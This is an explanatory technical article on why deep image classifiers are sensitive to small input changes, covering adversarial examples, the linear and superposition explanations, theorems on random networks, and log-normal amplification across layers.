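# Why small input changes can cause large output changes in deep networks, and whether the changes follow a normal distribution

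## What sensitivity to the input means

A neural network is sensitive to its input if a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* showed that good image classifiers can be sensitive in this way. Researchers had reasonably expected otherwise, because a tiny change to a photograph does not change what it shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that the classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and altered them too slightly for a person to notice, and AlexNet then labelled them incorrectly. In the printed examples, it labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The alteration averaged 0.0065 over 64 pictures, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. This is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

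The group made the alterations with an optimiser rather than at random. It searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel inside its legal range. They called the altered images adversarial examples. A perturbation is a small change added to an input. It is adversarial if someone chooses it to cause an error, and random if it is drawn from a probability distribution.

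Szegedy and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, show how much it matters whether a perturbation is chosen or random. One small network got about 2% of unseen digits wrong. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.062 raised that to 100%, while random noise of nearly the same size, 0.06, raised it to 2.2%. They suggested that adversarial inputs lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image hardly ever hits. They did not know how common the pockets were and left that question to later work.

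Networks newer than AlexNet have the same weakness. In a recent paper, *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin show that a change nobody can see makes a network classify a peacock as a scorpion. They write that experiments suggest all convolutional networks (a standard design for images) have this vulnerability on almost any image.

### From input to answer

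To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. The network is a function that turns this list into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A last step, softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

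A toy network with three inputs and three classes is enough to show the parts. Let its logits be

$$z_{\text{cat}} = 3x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3, \quad z_{\text{dog}} = x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3, \quad z_{\text{bird}} = -x_1 + x_2 + x_3.$$

For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) the logits are 2.1 for cat, 1.7 for dog and 0.3 for bird. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.37 and 0.09, so the answer is cat.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) defines the margin as the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, here 2.1 − 1.7 = 0.4. Other papers replace the correct class with the class the network originally chose, which gives the same margin whenever the original answer was right. The answer changes once the margin drops below zero.

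Logits are harder to read than probabilities, but they show large changes that softmax hides when the network is confident. With two classes, a margin of 10 between the logits gives a probability of 0.99995, and halving that margin only lowers the probability to 0.993.

The gradient of an output is the list of rates at which it changes with each input coordinate. For the cat logit it is (3, −1, 2): raise the first input by 0.01 and the logit goes up by 0.03. Stack the gradients of all the logits and the result is the Jacobian,

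$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a small perturbation $\epsilon$, each logit moves by approximately the matching row of the Jacobian times the perturbation:

$$z_c(x+\epsilon) \approx z_c(x) + \sum_i J_{c,i}\,\epsilon_i$$

The approximation is exact in the toy network because the formulas are linear. In a deep network, the Jacobian depends on the input, and the approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows.

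Accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the Jacobian. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) trained one digit classifier in the ordinary way and another with a penalty on large Jacobian entries. The square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries was 32.9 for the ordinary network and 1.1 for the penalised one, while their accuracies on clean test digits were 98.9% and 99.0%.

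### How small is small?

"Small" needs a ruler, and there are several. The two that matter most here are the L2 and L-infinity sizes of a perturbation $\epsilon$ with $n$ coordinates:

$$\|\epsilon\|_2 = \sqrt{\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \epsilon_n^2}, \qquad \|\epsilon\|_\infty = \max_i |\epsilon_i|$$

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single coordinate, and it ignores how many others change too.

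An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that switching one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.0 in both L-infinity and L2. That is the largest possible value for L-infinity but a modest one for L2, since switching every pixel would give 28. Changing every pixel by 0.05 instead, a faint shift across the whole picture, is twenty times smaller than the one-pixel change in L-infinity (0.05) but 40% larger in L2 (0.05 × 28 = 1.4).

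The gap widens with the number of coordinates. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and a change of 0.01 to each has an L2 size of almost 3.9. Szegedy and colleagues divided the L2 size by the square root of $n$, which gives a typical change per pixel, so their 0.062 on MNIST is an L2 size of about 1.7. Figures from different papers must be converted in this way before they can be compared. Neither measure captures what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of these distances matches human perception.

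### Worst case, typical case, rare case

The toy network has a margin of 0.4. The gradient of this margin is (2, −4, 3), the cat row of the Jacobian minus the dog row. If each input moves up or down by exactly 0.05, the eight possible combinations change the margin by ±0.45, ±0.25, ±0.15 or ±0.05.

The margin can drop by at most 0.45, which requires the first and third inputs to go down and the second to go up. The margin is then −0.05, so the classification changes from cat to dog.

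If the direction of each input change is chosen by a coin flip, the output typically changes less. The average change is zero because rises and falls cancel, and the root-mean-square change is 0.27, which is too small to change the answer.

Then there is the chance that the coin flips happen to land on the one harmful combination, which is one in eight.

These are three different quantities, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another. Their values are close together with three inputs, but not in an image, where many tiny changes can add up if they all push the output in the same direction. For linear classifiers, according to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs.

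*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) separates worst-case questions from a statistical one. The worst-case questions are whether any perturbation within a given size causes an error, how small a perturbation can be and still cause one, and which perturbation does the most damage. The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, is also a worst-case measure. The statistical question is how likely a random perturbation is to cause an error. Worst-case measures suit security, where an attacker picks the perturbation. For a scratched lens or a noisy sensor, the probability is usually more relevant, since most applications can tolerate a small risk.

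Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the probability an exact form. They take a function $s(x)$ that is zero or more when the network fails. For a changed answer, $s$ is just the margin with its sign reversed. They also take a distribution $p(x)$ from which the inputs come. The failure probability is then

$$P(s(X) \ge 0) = \int \mathbf{1}[s(x) \ge 0]\; p(x)\, dx,$$

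where the bracketed term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The formula contains $p$, so a network has no failure probability of its own, only one for a stated distribution. In the toy case, steps of 0.04 instead of 0.05 make failure impossible, and steps of 0.09 make it one in four.

A network can improve on one of these measures and still do very poorly on another. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), earlier work that added random perturbations during training made networks more reliable under random noise but left their worst-case robustness near zero. Similarly, *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) describes classifiers that withstand large random perturbations but change their answer under very small adversarial ones. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) cites work by Rice and colleagues on a continuum of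 measures from the average case to the worst case.

### The normal distribution and its tail

Suppose someone adds random noise to an image ten thousand times, records the change in the margin each time and plots a histogram. The normal, or Gaussian, distribution is one shape the histogram might have. It is the symmetric bell curve, with the density that NIST's *Normal Distribution*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives as

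$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, which is the centre of the curve. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square distance from the mean, and it sets the curve's width. The 0.27 in the toy example is a standard deviation.

The mean and standard deviation fix the entire normal curve, including the parts where no sample has ever landed. This makes the curve useful for studying rare failures, but also risky, because rare failures lie far from the centre, where the curve falls extremely fast. The second column below, from Knight's *Tables of the Normal Distribution*, gives the probability of landing more than a given distance above the mean. The last column gives the same probability for Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a heavier tail, rescaled to the same standard deviation.

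| Distance above the mean | Normal curve | About one in | Heavier-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.02275 | 44 | 0.025 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.00135 | 740 | 0.0059 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million | 0.00066 |
| 6 standard deviations | 0.00000000099 | 1 billion | 0.00029 |

At two standard deviations, where a sample of a few hundred has its last few points, the curves nearly agree. At six, they differ by a factor of almost 300,000. Distances that large are relevant to safety work. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) is inspired by aviation, where the guideline for the most serious failures is a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation.

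### The normality hypothesis

The normality hypothesis is the claim that output changes caused by random perturbations follow a normal distribution. It has no standard statement, but it is used most explicitly in RoMA, Levy and Katz's method for estimating how often random noise will make a classifier fail. RoMA samples the runner-up score, which is the highest probability the network gives to any class other than its original answer. It fits a normal curve to these scores, rescaling them first if they do not look normal, and uses the curve to estimate the probability of failure. In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI systems this way, but they call the assumption of normality the method's primary limitation and accept that it does not hold everywhere.

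As it stands, though, the claim is too vague to be true or false, because it doesn't specify what is random. In the toy network, using coin flips to change each input by plus or minus 0.05 allows only eight values for the change in the margin, so the distribution is not normal. With the same network and starting input, adding independent normal noise to each input makes the change in the margin exactly normal, because a weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. The starting input may also be random, if someone pools the changes from thousands of photographs instead of perturbing a single one. The network is steep around some photographs and nearly flat around others, so the pool mixes wide distributions with narrow ones, and such a mixture can have a heavy tail even if every distribution in it is normal.

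## Why many tiny changes can add up to a large one

In the three-input toy network, the most harmful small steps change the margin less than twice as much as steps with signs chosen by coin flip typically do. For a photograph, which has many thousands of inputs, the ratio is in the hundreds.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this gap to argue that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Others had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

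### The linear argument

An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels and discards any finer difference. A classifier therefore should not react to a perturbation that changes every pixel by less than one level.

The second premise is that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. With weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, a perturbation $\epsilon$ changes the output by $\sum_i w_i \epsilon_i$. Suppose each input may move by at most $e$. The largest increase comes from moving every input by exactly $e$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the output rises by

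$$e \sum_i |w_i| = e\,m\,n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, but the change in the output grows in proportion to their number.

If the signs are set by coin flips instead, most of the terms cancel, and the root-mean-square change is only $e\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which equals $e\,m\sqrt{n}$ when every weight has size $m$. Goodfellow and colleagues use this cancellation to explain why adding zero-mean noise during training does little to prevent adversarial examples.

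For the 224 × 224 colour image, $n$ is 150,528. If $e$ is one brightness level, or 1/255, and every weight has size 0.01, the aligned perturbation moves the output by 5.9 and the random one typically moves it by about 0.015. The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388. For random signs to have the same typical effect, each pixel value would have to change by about 388 brightness levels, which is impossible because there are only 256. The ratio is somewhat smaller if the weights differ in size, and about 310 if they follow a normal distribution.

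The same gap appears for perturbations of a fixed L2 length $r$. The best direction is along the weight vector $w$, which moves the output by $r\|w\|_2$. A direction drawn uniformly at random moves it by $r\|w\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and $w$. The squared cosines of the angles between a direction and $n$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each averages $1/n$, and the typical change is $r\|w\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. Here the largest change is exactly $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical one, whatever the weights are. In the photograph's 150,528 dimensions, a random direction achieves at least 1% of the largest possible increase in about one in 19,000 draws, and at least 2% in fewer than one in 200 trillion.

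Whether a large change in the output changes the answer also depends on how large the output was to begin with. If the image lined up with the weights as well as the perturbation does, the output would also be of order $m\,n$, and only a perturbation about as large as the image could cancel it. The argument therefore needs a third premise, that the image is poorly aligned with the weights. For a weight vector pointing in a random direction, the output $w \cdot x$ has a typical size of $\|w\|_2\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. A step of length $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ along the weights is enough to cancel an output of that size, and for the photograph this step is about 0.26% of the image's length. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", because a faint signal that matches the weights outweighs much stronger signals that are poorly aligned with them.

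### How linear are trained networks?

Deep networks are nonlinear. Many use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but the weights change whenever a unit's output switches to or from zero. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose components like the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

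"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this idea with an attack that would work poorly on a strongly curved function. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss at the original image, then moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign. It takes one step, without recomputing the gradient. When the step was 0.25 per pixel on MNIST digits, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, a nonlinear design built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

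A step of 0.25 leaves the digits readable, but it is not tiny. It is about four times the average size of the perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser found for their small MNIST network. The result is good evidence that the gradient remains a useful guide over a fairly long distance, but weaker evidence that the linear approximation is accurate there.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a less linear model, a shallow radial basis function network, whose units each respond only to inputs close to a particular stored pattern. The same attack made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, with low confidence in its errors. But every deeper model they built with enough curvature to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

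### Theorems on random networks

It is hard to prove anything about trained weights, but before training the weights are usually independent random numbers. For networks with such random weights, several groups have proved theorems based on the linear argument. The networks in these theorems have a single output, whose sign is the answer.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give the clearest picture of why they hold. Scale the input to have length $\sqrt{n}$ and the weights so that the output $f(x)$ has a typical size of about 1. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ then also has a length of about 1. If the function were exactly linear, its sign would change after a step of length

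$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2} \approx 1,$$

which is only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the input's length. It remains to show that the gradient hardly changes along the way. For smooth activations (the function applied at each unit), the rate at which the gradient changes is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, so over a step of length 1 it stays almost constant. At distances comparable to $\sqrt{n}$ the function may be very complicated, but the attack never has to go that far.

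ReLU networks need a different proof because their gradient jumps when a unit switches. Bubeck and colleagues show that few units switch. For any fixed step of length 1 in the photograph's 150,528 dimensions, their bound gives each unit at most about a 1.3% chance of switching. The proof must then limit switching for all possible steps at once, because an attacker picks the step after seeing the weights.

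Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind for L2 distance in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before and showed that the gradient stays long throughout a region around the input, so following it soon changes the output's sign. For two-layer networks, Bubeck and colleagues dropped the assumption of shrinking layers and showed that a single gradient step is enough. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limit on width by proving only that the function is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input.

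| Theorem | Network | Condition on width | Sufficient perturbation, as a share of the input's L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the previous one | 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth activation | Less than exponential in n | Constant/√n |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | Above about n log² n, below about exp(n^0.24) | Constant/√n |
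| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | Constant/√n; the constant grows exponentially with depth |
| Montanari and Wu | Two layers (extended to more), general activation | Grows with n, no upper limit | 1/√n times a factor that may grow as slowly as one likes |

Bartlett and colleagues can show that a network is nearly linear within a radius of about the square root of its narrowest width, counting the input as a layer and ignoring logarithmic factors. A single narrow layer therefore shrinks this region, but narrow layers also make the proof manageable. To show that the gradient changes little throughout a ball around the input, they check a fine grid of points, and the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. After a layer of 50 units, the image of the ball has at most 50 dimensions, however many inputs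 the network has, so they build a new grid each time the network becomes narrower than it has been before.

This effect requires limited depth. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a random ReLU network with at least $n^3$ layers, all suitably wide, is nearly constant with probability at least 0.9, meaning that its outputs for any two inputs of length 1 differ by a fraction of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. Such a network gives every input the same answer, so it has no adversarial examples. They leave open what happens at depths between these extremes.

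Their theorem for fixed depth establishes a mechanism, but not how wide a network must be for the mechanism to operate. Taken literally, it covers no real network, because the proof requires the narrowest width to exceed the logarithm of the widest, raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer and the other constants set to 1, the smallest useful width has nearly 800 digits.

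Experiments suggest that the effect appears in much smaller networks. Bubeck and colleagues drew random networks with one hidden layer and checked whether the output changed sign as they moved the input along the gradient. With more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, they found a sign change every time. This success rate is weak evidence on its own, because they allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which is not small for an input of length $\sqrt{50}$. The average step needed is stronger evidence, because it stayed about the same as the number of inputs $n$ grew, while the input's length grew as $\sqrt{n}$. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, although they had to be larger before the search always succeeded.

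All of this concerns networks before training, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. There is some evidence that small perturbations are still enough after training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, after scaling every digit to length 28. For most of 1,000 digits, they found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long, where $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ is 1. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable, but it covers training sets of no more than about $\sqrt{n}$ examples, which is fewer than 400 images for the photograph.

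A network can be almost perfectly linear near an input and still resist small changes to it if the gradient of the margin is small enough, because the distance to a changed answer is roughly the margin divided by the length of that gradient. Two training methods contrasted in the published version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper support this. Madry and colleagues tried to make networks robust by removing local near-linearity, while Qin and colleagues made them robust while keeping it. Near-linearity does explain why attacks are easy to find, because the gradient at the starting point already gives the direction to move in. A large Lipschitz constant does not explain this, because it shows only that the function is steep somewhere.

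### Explanations that start from the data

According to two other explanations, the cause lies in the data rather than in the network. One relies on isoperimetry, the geometric fact that in high-dimensional spaces most points lie close to the boundary of any set that is not negligibly small.

If inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 150,528 dimensions, a typical input has length 388. At least 99.6% of inputs then lie within a distance of 5 from any class that holds 1% of the probability, whatever its shape. The hardest shape to get close to is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Only the direction perpendicular to the boundary matters for reaching it, and the inputs have a standard deviation of just 1 along that direction. Random noise of length 5 rarely crosses the boundary because it typically moves the input by only 5/388 in that direction.

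According to Daniely and Schacham, Fawzi and colleagues used arguments of this kind for points spread evenly over a sphere, a ball or a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues extended them to data from certain generative models. The conclusion holds for every classifier that gives at least two answers reasonably often, including highly curved ones to which the linear argument does not apply.

The isoperimetry argument may be too sweeping. People recognise photographs without being fooled by these perturbations, so at least one good classifier of photographs apparently resists them. Daniely and Schacham argue that such cases are the interesting ones, and their theorem covers them because it assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed. Montanari and Wu raise a different objection, which is that isoperimetry shows that an error is nearby but doesn't explain why a simple algorithm finds it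 so quickly, since a boundary could be close to every image and still be very hard to locate.

Ilyas and colleagues give the other account, which concerns non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the correct label but that an imperceptible perturbation can alter substantially. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns to use any pattern that helps, including patterns that people do not notice. On this view, the attack adds real evidence for the wrong class.

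Non-robust features account well for a strange result from Ilyas and colleagues. They perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled the images with that class, and trained a network on them. The network still classified ordinary images correctly. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, it would have learned nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this result among the facts that any theory of adversarial examples must explain. Non-robust features also explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since both networks can learn the same patterns from similar data.

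Networks with random weights have adversarial examples even though they have learned nothing, so adversarial examples do not require predictive patterns in the data. But two independently drawn random networks have nearly perpendicular gradients in high dimensions, so an attack on one should have almost no effect on the other. Near-linearity alone therefore does not explain why attacks transfer between trained networks. Those networks must also have similar gradients, and training on similar data is the obvious reason why they would. Montanari and Wu note that the explanations based on non-robust features and near-linearity are compatible.

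### Features that share directions

Researchers have recently looked for the cause inside the network. Interpretability researchers often treat a hidden layer as a space in which each feature, such as "has fur" or "is in French", has its own direction. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. For example, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers.

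Overlap causes interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the sum is small, but an attacker can raise many of them slightly. If 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 1.0 to the reading. If the signs of those changes were random, the reading would typically change by only 0.07. The linear argument about pixels therefore also applies to features in a hidden layer.

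*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on an artificial task where the true class of any input could be computed, even after an attack. Each input coordinate was evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. A linear network passed this information through a hidden layer with fewer units than there were classes, so the classes' representations overlapped. The attacks that an optimiser found matched the direction predicted from these overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97.

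That match does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The predicted direction is the gradient of the margin in a linear network, which a good attack would follow whatever the cause. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same caution about the attack formula in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A better test was to widen the hidden layer until every class could have its own perpendicular direction, and all 1,000 attempted attacks then failed. The network was still linear, and a perturbation could still change its answer, but only by adding so much evidence for another class that the true answer changed too. Linearity does not make a network vulnerable to these attacks when its weights agree with the rule that defines the classes.

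Stevinson and colleagues also propose an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When features occurred independently in the training data, networks from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between features forced the networks into almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Correlations in the data can thus make different networks vulnerable in the same directions, even though each input coordinate is good evidence for its own class.

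The evidence from real images is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how well the overlaps predicted each attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-unit networks were also less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit networks. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had a similar effect in networks without a narrow layer. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6.

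Shi and colleagues report that robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat across these transformers. If overlap between class directions were the main cause of vulnerability, the networks with little overlap should have been much harder to attack. Something else must make them vulnerable, possibly overlap in earlier layers, where the features are unknown. Stevinson and colleagues' main measurements do not cover those layers, and they claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

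Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In small models that compressed 100 features into 20 units, they varied the amount of superposition and found that vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) lowered both. They could not vary superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions using sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt activity from the adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

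Other changes to a network could also make its activity easier to rebuild. Shi and colleagues report that Bereska and colleagues (2025) got a different result with another measure. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity was spread across an autoencoder's units, and found that this number can rise as a network becomes more robust. Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody has established how common this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

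## How a change grows or shrinks from layer to layer

Depth is another source of sensitivity. Each layer can stretch or shrink a perturbation as it passes through, and these effects multiply, so a small effect per layer can become very large over the whole network.

### The Jacobian as a product

Let $h_l$ be the list of numbers that layer $l$ computes before applying its activation function $\phi$. Each layer applies $\phi$ to the previous layer's numbers, multiplies the results by its weights $W_l$ and adds constants $b_l$, called biases:

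$$h_l = W_l\,\phi(h_{l-1}) + b_l.$$

Suppose a small change $u$ reaches $h_{l-1}$. Each unit multiplies its part of the change by the slope of $\phi$ at its current value, and the weights then mix the results. The layer's own Jacobian is therefore $J_l = W_l D_{l-1}$, where $D_{l-1}$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes. The first layer acts directly on the input, so $J_1 = W_1$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product

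$$J = J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_2\,J_1.$$

A ReLU has slope 1 when its unit is active and 0 when it is not, so $D_{l-1}$ just removes the weights leading out of inactive units.

If every layer makes a change 10% longer, 50 layers make it $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ times as long. If every layer makes it 10% shorter, 50 layers leave only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ of its original length. After 100 layers, the factors are about 13,800 and 0.00003.

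In real layers, the stretching factor depends on the direction of the change. For example, a layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second. Two such layers in a row quadruple a change to the first coordinate. But if the second layer instead halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, every change returns to its original length. Multiplying together each layer's largest factor therefore gives only an upper limit, which may be far above the actual growth.

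### Order and chaos in random networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out the typical factor for very wide networks with random weights. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width of the previous layer, and the biases from one with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Each unit then adds up many small random terms, so the values across a wide layer follow a normal distribution. With the activation tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, the variance of these values often settles at a fixed level $q^*$ within about four layers. From then on, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small random perturbation by an average of

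$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\right],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal number. The weights stretch the perturbation, and the flat parts of tanh shrink it. The length itself changes by $\sqrt{\chi}$, so the factors of 1.1 and 0.9 above correspond to $\chi = 1.21$ and $\chi = 0.81$.

When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and the representations of nearby inputs converge until they are almost identical in the later layers. When $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and the representations separate. The difference grows exponentially only while it is small. Because tanh is bounded, the similarity between the two representations eventually settles at a fixed value, however similar the inputs were.

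The boundary between the phases, where $\chi = 1$, is often called the edge of chaos. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) explains that it matters for training because the training gradient travels backwards through the same layers, and its squared length changes by the same factor $\chi$ at each one. The gradient therefore vanishes in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic phase.

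They also derived a depth scale, the number of layers over which information about the similarity of two inputs fades by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$. In the ordered phase it equals $-1/\ln\chi$. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and training worked up to about six depth scales. For $\chi = 0.9$ the depth scale is 9.5 layers, so the limit is about 57 layers. A very deep plain network therefore cannot be made robust at initialization by shrinking every change, because that would also shrink the differences between the inputs it has to tell apart.

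### Residual connections and normalisation

These calculations cover only plain, fully connected networks. Many deep networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input. The Jacobian of this sum is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the layer's output. If the second term is small, the layer's factor stays close to 1.

Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, give a formula for random ReLU networks of this kind. In a very wide network where the new computation has strength $\lambda$, the squared length grows by a factor of about $1+\lambda^2$ per layer. If a network of $L$ layers uses $\lambda^2 = 1/L$, the total growth stays below a factor of $e$ at any depth.

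Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size. Batch normalisation, a common form, does this using averages over a batch of inputs. It stops the signal from growing or vanishing, but it rescales the perturbation by the same factor, so the perturbation can still grow relative to the signal.

In *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, Labatie (2019) tracked this ratio through ReLU networks at the start of training. Without residual connections, networks failed as depth increased, with or without batch normalisation, because either the signal collapsed to a point or a line or the noise grew exponentially relative to the signal. With both residual connections and batch normalisation, the noise grew only as a power of the depth.

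Normalisation keeps each layer's contribution at about the same size, while residual connections add these contributions to a running total that keeps growing. Later layers therefore change the total by a smaller and smaller fraction, which can slow the growth of a perturbation. For example, if layer $k$ multiplies a perturbation by $1 + 1/k$, the total factor is 51 after 50 layers and 101 after 100. With a constant factor of 1.1 per layer, it is 117 after 50 layers and about 13,800 after 100.

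### Why the amplification is log-normal

In an infinitely wide random network, each layer multiplies the size of a small change by a fixed factor. In a network of finite width, that factor is an average over a limited number of units, so it varies randomly from layer to layer and from network to network. The total amplification is the product of these factors, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If there are many layers and their factors are roughly independent, this sum is close to normal by the central limit theorem. The total amplification is then approximately log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is approximately normal, and it has a long tail of large values.

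*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives an example in which the mean change is larger than the typical one. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean of the product is 1 for any number of layers. But 1.1 times 0.9 is 0.99, so the typical product after 100 layers is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. A few networks with unusually many factors of 1.1 keep the mean at 1.

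In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) proved that the amplification is approximately log-normal in fully connected ReLU networks whose depth and width are both large. They fixed one input and one perturbation direction, and drew the weights at random with the usual variance of 2 divided by the width.

The size of the spread follows from a short calculation. Each unit is active with probability one half. If it is active, it contributes twice the square of a standard normal number to the squared length, and otherwise it contributes nothing. This contribution has mean 1 and variance 5. Averaging over $n$ units reduces the variance to $5/n$, and $L$ layers add up to

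$$\beta = \frac{5L}{n}.$$

The logarithm of the squared amplification is then close to normal, with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta$. Both depend only on the ratio of depth to width, so 20 layers of 100 units give the same spread as 200 layers of 1,000. The table gives the resulting amplifications of length.

| Depth divided by width | Median amplification | Range for the middle 95% of networks |
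|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.72 to 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.29 to 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 2.6 |

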